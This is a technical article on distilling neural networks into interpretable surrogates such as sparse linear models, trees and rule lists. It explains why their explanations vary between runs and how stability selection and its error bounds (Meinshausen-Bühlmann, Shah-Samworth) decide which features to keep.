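# Stability selection for features, splits and rules in surrogate models distilled from neural networks

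## Surrogate models, pseudo-labels and unstable explanations

A surrogate model is a simple model trained to imitate a complicated one, called the teacher, usually because people can read the surrogate but not the teacher. The teacher is typically a neural network, and the surrogate might be a linear formula with five terms, a small decision tree or a short list of if-then rules. Researchers call this procedure model distillation. Distilling the same teacher twice often produces surrogates with different features or rules. Stability selection is a statistical response to this kind of instability. It refits a model on many subsamples and keeps only the features or rules that recur.

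### How distillation works

Distillation begins once the teacher, F, has finished training. The analyst generates inputs for the teacher using a rule called the sampler. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, added Gaussian noise to rows of the original data and, in categorical columns, switched to a neighbouring category with a small probability. The teacher's output F(x) for each sampled input x is called a pseudo-label because it is not checked against the real outcome. The analyst then fits the surrogate to the inputs and pseudo-labels as if they were ordinary data, but can always generate more of them with some extra computing time.

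Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the teacher's on inputs from the sampler. If the teacher outputs a class, fidelity can simply be the share of inputs on which the two agree. If it outputs a number, the usual measure is R²:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (F(xᵢ) − S(xᵢ))² / Σᵢ (F(xᵢ) − F̄)²

Here S(x) is the surrogate's output and F̄ is the average pseudo-label. A score of 1 means perfect imitation. A score of 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting F̄, and scores can be negative. Because the sums run over sampled inputs, a fidelity score depends on the sampler, and the same surrogate may score quite differently when the inputs come from another region.

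The sampler also determines which part of the input space the surrogate describes. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes global surrogates, which imitate the teacher over the whole input space, from local ones, which imitate it near a single case. The best-known local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). LIME generates random variations on the case, gives more weight to those closest to it, and fits a linear model with few terms.

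### The lasso, the greedy tree and the rule list

The few terms usually come from the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on its coefficients. Given pseudo-labels yᵢ, the lasso finds the coefficients β that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

The first sum is the squared error. The second is a penalty of λ per unit of each coefficient's absolute value. This penalty keeps a feature's coefficient at exactly zero unless the feature correlates strongly enough with what the other features leave unexplained, and λ sets that threshold. A high λ therefore gives a sparse model, in which the lasso selects only a few features by giving them nonzero coefficients. As λ falls, the lasso adds features, each time choosing the one that correlates best with the remaining error. When two features correlate almost equally well with that error, a slightly different set of queries can change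 which one is selected first.

A decision tree sends each input down a series of yes-or-no questions of the form "is feature j above c?". A feature together with its cut point c is a split. The standard algorithm, CART, is greedy: at each node it tries the available splits, takes the best one, and never goes back. For classification, "best" commonly refers to the Gini index of a node,

g = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

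where pₖ is the share of class k among the inputs that reach the node. A node with only one class scores 0, and an even mix of two classes scores 0.5. The algorithm averages the index over the two child nodes, weighted by how many inputs each receives, and picks the split with the lowest average.

Suppose 100 queries reach a node, 50 of each class. Split A sends 40 positives and 10 negatives to the left, and the reverse to the right, for a Gini index of 0.320. Split B sends 39 positives and 11 negatives to the left, for an index of 0.343. A is chosen because its index is lower, but if two queries had fallen on the other side of B's cut point, the splits would have tied. Such a change matters more than a change in a single lasso coefficient, because every later split works on the inputs that earlier splits pass down. Zhou and colleagues point out that a change near the top can therefore cascade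 through the rest of the tree.

Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a rule that gives a prediction when all the conditions along the path hold. *ReasonX* (2026) reads trees this way and gives each leaf a fidelity, which is the estimated probability that the teacher would make the same prediction there. A rule list is an ordered series of rules without a tree. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, give an example from mammography data. If the mass has an ill-defined margin and the patient is 60 or older, the risk of malignancy is 90.20%. Otherwise, if the shape is irregular, it is 82.46%. Otherwise, if the margin is spiculated (spiky), it is 44.83%, and for everyone else it is 5.74%. This is a falling rule list, so the risks must decrease from each rule to the next. The order matters because the rule about irregular shape applies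 only to patients who don't meet the conditions of the first rule.

### One patient, a hundred explanations

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, showed how much a surrogate can change between runs. They trained a random forest, which takes a vote among decision trees (500 here), to tell malignant from benign cases in a standard breast-cancer dataset with 569 cases and 30 features. The forest classified about 95% of unseen cases correctly. They then ran LIME 100 times to explain the forest's prediction for a single test case. Each run drew 1,000 new synthetic points around the case and used the lasso to choose five features.

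Only three features appeared in all 100 explanations, and their order varied. The other two places in the top five went to different features in different runs, although the forest, the patient and the settings were always the same. A doctor who ran LIME once would have seen a ranking of five features, with no sign that some were there because of random sampling.

The teacher there was a forest, but networks do not escape the problem. The same paper trained a recurrent neural network to predict sepsis from 24 hourly readings of 25 variables, which LIME treats as 600 separate features. To compare runs, the authors used the Jaccard index, the number of features two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Over 20 repetitions with 1,000 synthetic points each, the average index for the single top feature was 0.37 for one patient and 0.31 for another. With one feature per set the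 index can only be 0 or 1, so roughly two pairs of runs in three disagreed about which feature mattered most. For the full top five the averages were 0.26 and 0.18. (Two sets of five that share two features score 0.25.)

Trees and rule lists behave similarly. Zhou, Xu and Hooker held a random forest fixed, redrew 1,000 queries 100 times, and recorded which features a tree of depth three used at each node. On the mammography data, the most common tree appeared in 44% of repetitions and the second most common in 20%. These two differ only in the age bracket tested at one of the lowest nodes. The third and fourth most common trees, at 18% and 9%, start with a different feature from the first two. On the breast-cancer data, the most common tree appeared in 11% of repetitions. Two rule lists for the mammography data, found in 21% and 19% of repetitions, contained the same three rules in a different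 order, so how unstable the lists look depends partly on whether reordered lists count as the same.

Good surrogates often differ so much because many of them are about equally good. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys work on the Rashomon set, the collection of models whose loss lies within a small tolerance of the best achievable. Members of this set can predict almost equally well and still have quite different structures. If a teacher has a large Rashomon set of surrogates, small chance differences in the queries can determine which one the fitting algorithm returns.

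### Where the variation comes from

Three things can differ between one distillation and the next.

One source of instability is the draw of queries, the only thing that changed in the breast-cancer demonstration. Zhou, Xu and Hooker call its effect Monte Carlo variability. More queries reduce it, but the number needed can be very large when two candidates are nearly tied.

Another source of instability is randomness in fitting the surrogate. Fitting a lasso involves essentially no randomness, and fitting a greedy tree involves little beyond tie-breaking. The usual algorithm for falling rule lists, however, searches by random sampling and can get stuck in one region of the possible lists, so two searches over identical pseudo-labels may return different lists. Zhou, Xu and Hooker dealt with this by pooling searches from ten separate synthetic datasets.

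The last source of instability is the teacher's training. Retraining the network from another random starting point or on another sample of data produces a somewhat different function with its own surrogate. Querying the old network, however many times, cannot determine the new one's outputs.

These are easy to confuse. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Tilia*, name the same three components and tested LIME on a small dataset of iris flowers, with a random forest as teacher. When they fixed every random seed, two runs gave identical explanations. When they left the forest's seed free and used five different seeds for the sampler and the surrogate, the explanations diverged. They conclude that the sampler is the main cause. Yet explanations also differed between two runs that used the same five seeds, when only the forest could vary. The experiment seems to show that both the queries and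 the teacher matter, but it doesn't settle which matters more.

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also examines sensitivity to LIME's settings, such as the number of samples and their distance from the case being explained. These settings can change an explanation as much as random sampling can, but an analyst chooses them and can report them. The effect of random sampling is harder to report usefully without repeating the sampling.

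### Stable, faithful and accurate are three different things

Producing the same surrogate every time is a poor criterion on its own, even when the aim is to fix unstable explanations. A surrogate that always selected the same five features, regardless of the teacher's predictions, would be perfectly stable, but its choice of features would carry no information about the teacher.

Something milder than that happens in practice. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, explained a neural network with four hidden layers on eight datasets, using three kinds of local surrogate: a linear model, an ordinary decision tree, and a "neural" decision tree with soft splits that gradient descent can adjust. They measured fidelity by R². For stability they repeated the sampling, turned each explanation into a list of feature weights, and averaged the cosine similarity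 between pairs of lists, where 1 means that the weights always keep the same proportions. Three of the eight datasets show the range of results:

| Dataset | Measure | Linear | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | Stability | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| | Fidelity | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Digits | Stability | 0.980 | 0.961 | 0.816 |
| | Fidelity | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
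| Diabetes | Stability | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| | Fidelity | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |

On California Housing, the linear surrogate gave practically the same explanation every time while missing about 70% of the variation in the network's output. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos say the stability of LIME variants with linear surrogates is "often a byproduct of the surrogate's inflexibility", which seems right. A linear model fits a curved surface badly, but with enough points, repeated fits produce nearly the same model. Stable linear surrogates don't always fit badly, though. On the diabetes data, the linear surrogate was both stable and fairly faithful.

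These near-perfect scores may look hard to square with the shuffling features in the breast-cancer demonstration. Part of the answer is probably the yardstick. Large weights dominate a cosine similarity, so it can stay near 1 while minor features swap places, and those swaps are exactly what a comparison of selected sets picks up. Li and colleagues did compare sets, with a random forest as teacher, and stability and fidelity still came apart. On a dataset of speech sounds with five features, standard LIME had a fidelity of only 0.21 and almost no disagreement between runs. On one with 168 features its fidelity was 0.67, and the runs disagreed heavily. (With five features to choose from there is not much room to disagree.)

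Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate matches the teacher but doesn't measure whether the teacher is right. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92, but it predicted the actual costs less accurately than a linear model that Eshbaugh fitted directly to them. The R² against the actual costs was 0.67 for the surrogate, 0.78 for the directly fitted linear model and 0.87 for the network.

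The size of that gap may be peculiar to this case. If a network's errors contain no linear trend, its best linear imitation and the best linear model of the data are the same model, so the gap points to a linear bias in this network, or to some difference in how Eshbaugh fitted and scored the two. A second experiment, on California house prices, gives clearer evidence. Eshbaugh trained on the middle 80% of the income range and tested both there and at the extremes. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle and the top tenth, so fidelity alone could not show that the surrogate predicted prices clearly worse than the network in the middle but slightly better in the top tenth.

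None of this counts against the surrogate if the goal is to understand the teacher, because a surrogate that closely imitates a bad teacher should also predict badly. But it is a mistake to take "the surrogate uses age" to mean that age drives insurance costs.

### From the surrogate back to the teacher

Even the weaker claim, that the teacher uses age, does not necessarily follow. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a neural controller for a simulated power grid into a decision tree with 100 leaves. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. It also performed better than the network, keeping the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, against 37 for the network. When they shuffled input values to test what each model depended on, they found that the network relied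 mainly on how heavily loaded the power lines were, and the tree on how the grid's elements connect to its busbars. They acknowledge that shuffling can mislead when inputs are correlated. Still, it would apparently have been wrong to infer from the tree's first split what the network relied on most.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) provides terms for such failures. An explanation may change with the sample (estimation error), even the best available explanation may fit badly (misspecification), or equally good explanations may contradict each other (non-identifiability). The analyst may also claim something other than what was measured. The unstable LIME lists show estimation error, the rigid linear surrogates show misspecification, and a report on the grid controller that relied on its tree would risk a mismatch between measurement and claim.

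How much this instability matters depends on what the surrogate is for. Zhou and colleagues noted in 2018 that if a tree replaces the teacher and makes the predictions itself, its splits explain those predictions, even if they were chosen partly by chance. That argument no longer applies when the tree is used to learn about the teacher, and a split that would disappear with another draw of queries is hardly worth reporting. An analyst therefore needs a way to decide which of the surrogate's features, splits and rules to report as findings about the teacher.

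## How stability selection works and what its original bound assumes

Stability selection decides which features, splits or rules to keep by counting how often each one recurs when the analyst refits the surrogate on random halves of the queries. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2010), in *Stability selection*, proposed the method for measured data, such as gene readings paired with a laboratory outcome, and did not discuss pseudo-labels. Statisticians had counted recurring variables before, and Torsten Hothorn, in comments printed with the paper, traced the practice to a 1992 article on models of survival times. The paper's new contribution was a bound on the expected number of false items kept.

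### The algorithm

Stability selection is a wrapper around an existing fitting algorithm, called the base selector, which takes a dataset and returns a set of selected items. With the lasso as base selector, the items are features. For a dataset of n rows, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a range of penalties λ and a threshold τ between 0.5 and 1.
2. Draw half the rows at random, without replacement.
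3. Run the lasso on those rows at every penalty in the range, and record which features it selects at each one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 100 times, drawing a new half each time.
5. For each feature and each penalty, compute the selection frequency, which is the share of subsamples in which the lasso selected that feature at that penalty.
6. Keep every feature whose highest frequency across the range reaches τ.

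If the lasso selects a feature in 83 of 100 subsamples at the penalty where it selects that feature most often, the feature's maximum selection frequency is 0.83. Stability selection then keeps the feature at a threshold of τ = 0.6 but drops it at τ = 0.9.

Because step 6 uses the highest frequency, the analyst chooses a range of penalties rather than a single one. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that the exact range made little difference, as long as it was sensible. Two of the discussants, Tso-Jung Yen and Yu-Min Yen, pointed out that a range extending too close to zero can push almost every frequency towards 1, because a penalty near zero lets almost every feature in when a subsample has more rows than there are features. Subsamples in distillation usually do have more rows than features, since the teacher is easy to query and has a fixed number of inputs.

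Each subsample contains half the data, partly because this imitates the bootstrap (resampling n rows with replacement) with less computation. The bound also depends on this subsample size. Hofner, Boccuto and Göker (2018) warn in *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* that the size should not be adjusted, because larger subsamples would need a different bound.

The selection frequency of item k estimates its selection probability π_k, the chance that the base selector picks k on a fresh sample of n/2 rows. Shah and Samworth (2011) point out in *Variable selection with error control* that this frequency is generally a biased estimate of the chance on a full sample of n rows. A feature with a weak effect may be easy to find in the whole dataset but miss the threshold because half the rows are too few to show the effect.

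Stability selection takes a moderate amount of computing. When there are more features than rows, the time to fit a lasso grows with the square of the number of rows, so fitting one to half the rows takes a quarter of the time of a full fit, and 100 such fits take as long as 25 full fits. That is about three times as long as tenfold cross-validation, the usual way to choose a penalty, which tests each candidate penalty on rows left out of the fit.

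### Stability paths and the riboflavin experiment

A common way to inspect a lasso is to plot each feature's coefficient against the penalty, which gives the feature's regularisation path. A stability path plots the feature's selection frequency against the penalty instead. Meinshausen and Bühlmann compared the two kinds of plot on data about riboflavin (vitamin B2) production by the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*. Each of the 115 samples had a production rate and the activity of 4,088 genes.

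To find out which selections were false, they picked six genes at random from the 200 that correlated most strongly with riboflavin production, left those unchanged, and shuffled the readings of the other 4,082 genes across the samples. They used the same shuffle for every gene, so the shuffled genes kept their correlations with each other but lost any real connection to the outcome.

On the lasso's regularisation path, three of the six intact genes stood out. The other three were hidden among the shuffled ones, and any penalty low enough to admit all six also admitted a large number of shuffled genes. Cross-validation did not solve the problem, since the model it chose included 14 shuffled genes. On the stability path, at least four intact genes stood clearly above the rest, and the first four genes that stability selection chose were all intact. (With a randomised version of the lasso,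 all six rose above every shuffled gene.)

The experiment is good evidence that recurrence separates real signal from shuffled noise better than coefficient size does. It is less clear that a method should select four of the six intact genes. Ismaïl Ahmed and Sylvia Richardson reanalysed the data for the published discussion and found that testing the genes one at a time, with a standard correction for the number of tests, picked out five of the six. When they fitted a regression to the six intact genes alone, only one had a p-value below 0.05, and three had p-values below 0.10. They doubted that a method that considers the genes jointly should select more than three. An intact gene can correlate with the outcome and still add little once the other five are in the model, so whether leaving it out is a mistake depends on what the analyst wanted to know.

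John Shawe-Taylor and Shiliang Sun tried stability selection on a prediction problem, which is closer to what a surrogate has to do. They predicted cholesterol levels from 793 features, most of them genetic. An ordinary lasso kept 109 features on average and had a typical error of 0.707. After stability selection with a threshold of 0.5, a lasso on about 11 features had an error of 0.713, only slightly higher.

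### The bound and its three assumptions

The bound divides the p candidate items into relevant items, S, and a null set, N, whose members count as false if selected. For a linear model, Meinshausen and Bühlmann put a feature in N if its true coefficient is zero. One discussant, Christian Hennig, objected that in realistic problems hardly any coefficient is exactly zero, and Rebecca Nugent and colleagues added that the "true structure" is not well defined when the model is wrong. However, the proof does not use the coefficients, so it works for any null set that meets the assumptions.

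Let V be the number of null items that stability selection keeps, and let q be the average number of items that the base selector picks on one subsample, counting an item if it appears at any penalty in the range. Theorem 1 of the 2010 paper gives a bound on the expected number of false selections, E(V):

E(V) ≤ q² / (p(2τ − 1)), for τ between ½ and 1

The theorem has three assumptions:

- *Independence.* The rows are independent draws from a single distribution.
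- *Exchangeability.* Relabelling the null items would not change the joint distribution of which ones the base selector picks. Hofner and colleagues say that in practice this means every null item has the same selection probability, which for features would require, for example, that they all correlate equally with the relevant features and with the outcome.
- *The guessing condition.* The base selector does no worse than random guessing. Formally, the ratio of relevant to null items among its picks is, on average, at least |S|/|N|, the ratio among all the candidates.

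The guessing condition is weak. If 10 of 1,000 features are relevant and the lasso selects 50, random selection would find 0.5 relevant features on average, and the lasso only has to match that average.

### Why the bound holds

The proof bounds the probability that stability selection keeps a single null item, k. It is easiest to follow with one penalty and specific numbers, so suppose that p = 1,000, q = 50 and τ = 0.6.

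Step 1 limits the chance that the base selector picks k on one half-sample. Let u be the average number of relevant items it picks and v the average number of null items, so that u + v = q. By the guessing condition, u is at least v|S|/|N|. Therefore

q ≥ v(1 + |S|/|N|) = vp/|N|

and v/|N| ≤ q/p. The left side is the average selection probability of a null item. Exchangeability makes this a statement about every null item, because they all share the same probability. So π_k is at most q/p, or 0.05 in the example.

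Step 2 splits the data at random into two halves, which are independent because the rows are independent draws from one distribution. The base selector therefore picks k on both halves with probability π_k², which is at most (q/p)², or 0.0025. The strength of the method comes from this squaring, which lowers a selection probability of 0.95 only to about 0.90 but reduces one of 0.05 by a factor of twenty.

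Step 3 relates joint selection by the two halves to the selection frequency. Suppose that, across all the ways to split one dataset in half, the base selector picks k in a share τ of the halves. The left half then misses k in a share 1 − τ of the splits, and so does the right half. Even if the two never miss k in the same split, their misses cover at most a share 2(1 − τ) of the splits, so both halves pick k in a share of at least 2τ − 1. With a frequency of 0.6, for example, both halves pick k in at least 20% of splits. At τ = 0.5 the guaranteed share is zero, so the threshold must be above 0.5.

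Step 4 applies Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that is never negative: if its average is m, the probability that it reaches a level a is at most m/a. The quantity here is the share of splits in which both halves pick k. By step 2 its average over datasets is at most 0.0025, and by step 3 it must reach at least 0.2 for stability selection to keep k. The probability of keeping k is therefore at most 0.0025/0.2 = 0.0125. In symbols, this is (q/p)²/(2τ − 1). There are at most p null items, so adding up their probabilities gives

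E(V) ≤ p × (q/p)² / (2τ − 1) = q² / (p(2τ − 1))

In the example, the bound is 12.5 false selections. Raising τ to 0.9 increases the required share of splits from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers the bound to about 3.1. Step 4 adds no assumptions. The same argument works for a range of penalties if "picks k" means "picks k at some penalty in the range", which is why q counts items that way.

Step 3 considers every possible half of the data, but even 15 rows have 6,435 subsets of seven, so analysts use about 100 random halves instead. Shah and Samworth list this difference between the theorem and practice as a drawback. With 100 halves, a frequency near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.05, so an item can land on the wrong side of the threshold by chance. Axel Gandy suggested drawing more subsamples for borderline items until it is clear which side they are on. Drawing the subsamples as complementary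 pairs, meaning two disjoint halves at a time, removes the mismatch between theorem and practice.

The bound can fail when the null features are not exchangeable. Suppose that 20 of 990 null features track relevant features so closely that the lasso selects them on every subsample. It also selects the 10 relevant features every time, along with 20 other null features that vary between subsamples. The average number selected is still q = 50, and the guessing condition holds easily. But stability selection keeps at least 20 false features at any threshold, above the theorem's bound of 12.5 at τ = 0.6 and far above its bound of 3.1 at τ = 0.9. More subsamples would not help, because the lasso selects the same 20 false features every time.

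### Choosing q and the threshold

An analyst can read the bound backwards, starting from a tolerable number of false selections. For a target E, the largest allowable q is

q = √(E × p × (2τ − 1))

With 1,000 candidates, a target of one false selection allows q to be about 28 at τ = 0.9 and about 14 at τ = 0.6. To enforce this on the lasso, the analyst lowers the penalty until q features have entered and stops there. The same formula can limit the probability of making any false selection at all, because that probability is never larger than E(V). A limit of 5% at τ = 0.9 leaves room for only six features per subsample. The table shows the bound for several combinations with p = 1,000:

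| Average picks per subsample (q) | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.75 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 3.1 |

Hofner and colleagues recommend fixing the target and preferably the threshold τ, computing q, and then checking that q is large enough to include all the relevant items. Selection frequencies at any one penalty sum to at most q, so at most q/τ items can reach the threshold at that penalty. If q is very small, stability selection will miss relevant items.

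An analyst can instead fix q and solve for τ, which gives τ = ½ + q²/(2pE). Lecture slides from ETH Zürich work through a case with 1,000 features and a target of five false selections. Taking the lasso's top 10 features on each subsample requires a threshold of only 0.51, and taking the top 30 requires 0.59. The slides recommend choosing a fairly large q and letting stability selection shorten the list. They also note that, because p is in the denominator, adding columns of pure noise to the data tightens the bound. This sometimes helps in practice, but it makes relevant features harder to find.

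When there are few candidates, the formula can give a threshold above 1, which no selection frequency can reach. Yen and Yen applied it to a diabetes dataset with 10 features, where their range of penalties selected 4.57 features on average. For a target of two false selections, the required threshold was 1.02.

Surrogates often have this problem. In the breast-cancer demonstration by Zhou and colleagues, LIME chose five of 30 features on every run. Even if all three assumptions held, the bound would be 1.0 false selections at τ = 0.9 and 4.2 at τ = 0.6. The second bound is a weak guarantee, because at most eight features could qualify at that threshold. For their sepsis network, with 600 candidate features, choosing five features per run would give bounds of 0.05 and 0.2 at the same thresholds.

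The actual number of false selections can be far below the bound. Hui Zou simulated 200 rows with 4,000 independent features, 10 of them relevant, and used a base selector that takes the features most correlated with the outcome. With q set so that the bound was 1, stability selection made an average of 0.09 false selections at τ = 0.6 and 0.01 at τ = 0.9. But it found an average of only 5.9 of the 10 relevant features at τ = 0.6 and 3.2 at τ = 0.9, although the base selector alone had found more than nine. With 800 rows and 20,000 features, stability selection found all ten at both thresholds.

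Much of the slack in the bound comes from Markov's inequality, which is exact only if the share of joint selections is always either zero or 2τ − 1. Shah and Samworth found that the share's real distribution can be very different.

Zou's results also qualify Meinshausen and Bühlmann's original claim that thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 tend to give very similar results. In the smaller simulation, moving from one end of that range to the other (and adjusting q to keep the bound at 1) reduced the number of discoveries by nearly half. Richardson found the bound restrictive on the riboflavin data too. With q = 57, which gives a bound of 1 at τ = 0.9, only one gene reached the threshold. With q = 3.9 and τ = 0.6, three genes reached it, with a bound of 0.02. Extending the range of penalties until a fourth gene reached the threshold raised the bound to 3.8.

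### How strong the assumptions are

Meinshausen and Bühlmann call the guessing condition "quite harmless", and for most problems it probably is, but Cun-Hui Zhang described a case in which the lasso seems to violate it. In his example, 25 independent features contribute equally to an outcome with no noise, so each has a correlation of only 0.2 with the outcome. Every null feature has a correlation of 0.1 with each of the 25. These small correlations add up, giving each null feature a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, so the lasso picks a null feature first. The problem arises in this example when the lasso picks fewer features than are relevant. A sparse surrogate of a network that uses many inputs would also do that, although the correlations would have to be unusual too.

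Exchangeability is the more serious restriction. Meinshausen and Bühlmann admit that it is perhaps stronger than one would wish and is not guaranteed to hold for real data, though they describe cases where it does. An earlier version of their paper, *Stability Selection* (2009), required only that the null features be exchangeable among themselves, for instance by being independent of each other. That is not enough, because a null feature could still correlate with a relevant feature, and the lasso would then select it more often than the other null features. The published version corrects this by requiring that shuffling the labels of the null features leave the joint distribution of all the features and the outcome unchanged.

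The exchangeability assumption holds, for example, in a linear model whose features are jointly normal, with equal variances and the same correlation between every pair. Relabelling the null features does not change the distribution of the features, and the outcome depends only on the relevant ones, so any base selector that ignores column order must treat all null features alike. However, *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) calls the theorem's assumptions unachievable in practice and notes that any small change to the covariance matrix breaks exchangeability.

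*High-Dimensional Inference* (2014) also calls the condition restrictive, but says it seems far from necessary. These judgements can be reconciled, because the proof uses exchangeability only to show that each π_k is at most q/p, and small departures from that have little effect. If half the null items had a selection probability of 0.03 and the other half 0.07, instead of 0.05 for all, the same argument would give a bound of 14.5 rather than 12.5. A few null items with selection probabilities near 1 have a much larger effect, as the 20 tracking features did.

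Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested whether the bound survives on real features, where exchangeability most probably fails. They took the riboflavin genes and a second dataset of 660 DNA sequence patterns, and generated artificial outcomes from between 1 and 12 randomly chosen features, so that they knew which selections were false. They varied the noise as well, and ran each of 72 settings 20 times. Stability selection found nearly as many relevant features as a cross-validated lasso with far fewer false ones, and the number of false selections stayed close to or below the target. (They give the target as 2.5, although the settings they report, q = √(0.8p) and τ = 0.6, work out to 4.)

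Shawe-Taylor and Sun noted that this result could mean either that exchangeability held well enough in these datasets or that it failed without affecting the bound. Zou's simulation makes the second explanation plausible, since a bound that loose can still hold when the null items are quite unequal. It might not hold if several null features closely track relevant ones. Zhang asked whether the exchangeability assumption could be tested and urged caution, because many people who would use the inequality are not statisticians.

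Analysts still use the theorem in its original form. *Data-Adaptive Automatic Threshold Calibration for Stability Selection* (2025), which chooses τ from the data, assumes both exchangeability and the guessing condition for its error control. In 2010, Meinshausen and Bühlmann saw no way to get equally general error control without an assumption like exchangeability. Shah and Samworth later did so by bounding the number of selected items that have a low selection probability, instead of the number of selected null items.

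## Bounds that drop exchangeability: complementary pairs and later refinements

The original proof uses exchangeability and the guessing condition together only to keep every null item's selection probability at or below q/p. Shah and Samworth need neither assumption, because they bound the number of rarely selected items that are kept, whether or not those items are null. Their result holds for any base selector.

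They also change the subsampling by splitting the data into a complementary pair of halves in each round and running the base selector on both, so B pairs give 2B fits. They recommend B = 50, which takes as much computing time as 100 ordinary subsamples. When the outcome was a class, they kept the class proportions equal across halves, because a random half of a small dataset can contain no examples of one class.

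### The bound on rarely selected items

For any cutoff θ between 0 and 1, let L_θ be the set of items whose selection probability π_k is at most θ. Theorem 1(i) of Shah and Samworth applies to any threshold τ above ½:

E(L_θ items kept) ≤ θ/(2τ − 1) × E(L_θ items picked on one half-sample)

Their example has p = 1,000 and q = 50. Setting θ = q/p = 0.05 makes L_θ the set of items whose selection probability is no higher than average. At τ = 0.6 the factor is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, so stability selection keeps, on average, at most a quarter as many of these items as the base selector picks on one half-sample. At τ = 0.9 the bound falls to a sixteenth.

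An analyst doesn't know how many of the 50 picks come from L_θ, but the number cannot exceed q. Substituting q gives 12.5 at τ = 0.6, the same as the original bound. With θ = q/p, the substitution always gives the original formula, q²/(p(2τ − 1)), but it now applies to a different set of items, those in L_θ, and requires weaker assumptions.

With a single pair, the selection frequency can only be 0, ½ or 1, so any threshold above ½ requires the base selector to pick the item on both halves. The halves are independent, so this happens with probability π_k². For an item in L_θ, π_k² is at most θπ_k, and summing θπ_k over L_θ gives θ times the average number of L_θ items picked on one half-sample. With more pairs, the two-halves argument from the original proof applies to the pairs the analyst drew, which brings in the factor 1/(2τ − 1). The proof bounds each item separately and adds up the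 bounds, so the items need not be exchangeable.

The theorem still requires the rows to be independent draws from one distribution, because otherwise the probabilities for the two halves could not be multiplied.

### Rarely selected items and false items

The weaker assumptions give a weaker guarantee, as the earlier example of features that track relevant ones shows. There the lasso picked 10 relevant features and 20 false ones on every subsample, plus another 20 that varied among the remaining 970. Suppose those 970 are about equally likely to be picked. Then L_0.05 contains only them, and the theorem limits the number kept from this group to 5 at τ = 0.6 and 1.25 at τ = 0.9. Both limits are correct, but stability selection also keeps the 20 false features that the lasso picks every time. Their selection probability is 1, so they lie outside L_0.05 and the theorem does not limit how many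 of them are kept.

Shah and Samworth acknowledge this and regard the selection probabilities as the fundamental quantities, since a method built on a base selector can at best keep what that selector picks often and drop what it picks rarely. They also argue that defining signal and noise precisely does not help in understanding the procedure. This is a fair account of what such a method can do, but the analyst still has to show that the frequently selected items are the right ones.

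Hofner and colleagues argue that the difference matters little in practice. If exchangeability and the guessing condition hold, every null item belongs to L_θ at θ = q/p, so the theorem limits false selections. If exchangeability fails because the base selector picks a null item more often than average due to its strong correlation with relevant items, they find it hard to think of that item as noise.

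This is reasonable for a screening study, where a gene that closely tracks a relevant gene may be a useful lead. It is less convincing when the question is which inputs a network uses, because an input can closely track another without affecting the network's output. Selection frequencies also do not always distinguish such items clearly from relevant ones. In a simulation in *2D Stability Selection* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2026), the lasso picked ten correlated but irrelevant features in 47% of half-samples on average, compared with 56% for four weak but relevant ones.

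### Missed items

A companion result, Theorem 1(ii), limits the number of often-picked items that stability selection drops. Let H_θ be the items with π_k above θ. For any threshold τ below ½,

E(H_θ items dropped) ≤ (1 − θ)/(1 − 2τ) × E(H_θ items missed on one half-sample)

At θ = 0.9 and τ = 0.4, the factor is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Among items that the base selector picks more than 90% of the time, stability selection misses, on average, at most half as many as a single run of the base selector.

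The two parts of the theorem never apply at the same threshold, since one needs τ above ½ and the other needs τ below it. Above ½, Markov's inequality, applied directly, still shows that the chance of dropping item k is at most (1 − π_k)/(1 − τ). An item with a selection probability of 0.95 has at most a 12.5% chance of missing a threshold of 0.6, but at a threshold of 0.9 the bound rises to 50%.

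### Tighter bounds from the shape of a distribution

Markov's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution of the share of pairs in which both halves select an item. At τ = 0.6, the worst case is a share of exactly 0.2 in a few datasets and zero in all the others. In simulations by Shah and Samworth, the share for rarely selected items was usually zero, and larger shares were steadily less likely.

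Their first refinement assumes that the distribution is unimodal, meaning that it has a single peak. This rules out the isolated spike at 0.2. The worst case that remains is a spike at zero plus a flat stretch from zero up to about 0.4. Only half of that stretch lies above 0.2, so the bound falls by about half. For B pairs and θ up to 0.577, the factor 1/(2τ − 1) becomes

- 1/(2(2τ − 1 − 1/(2B))) for thresholds up to ¾ (and not too close to ½)
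- 4(1 − τ + 1/(2B))/(1 + 1/B) for thresholds above ¾

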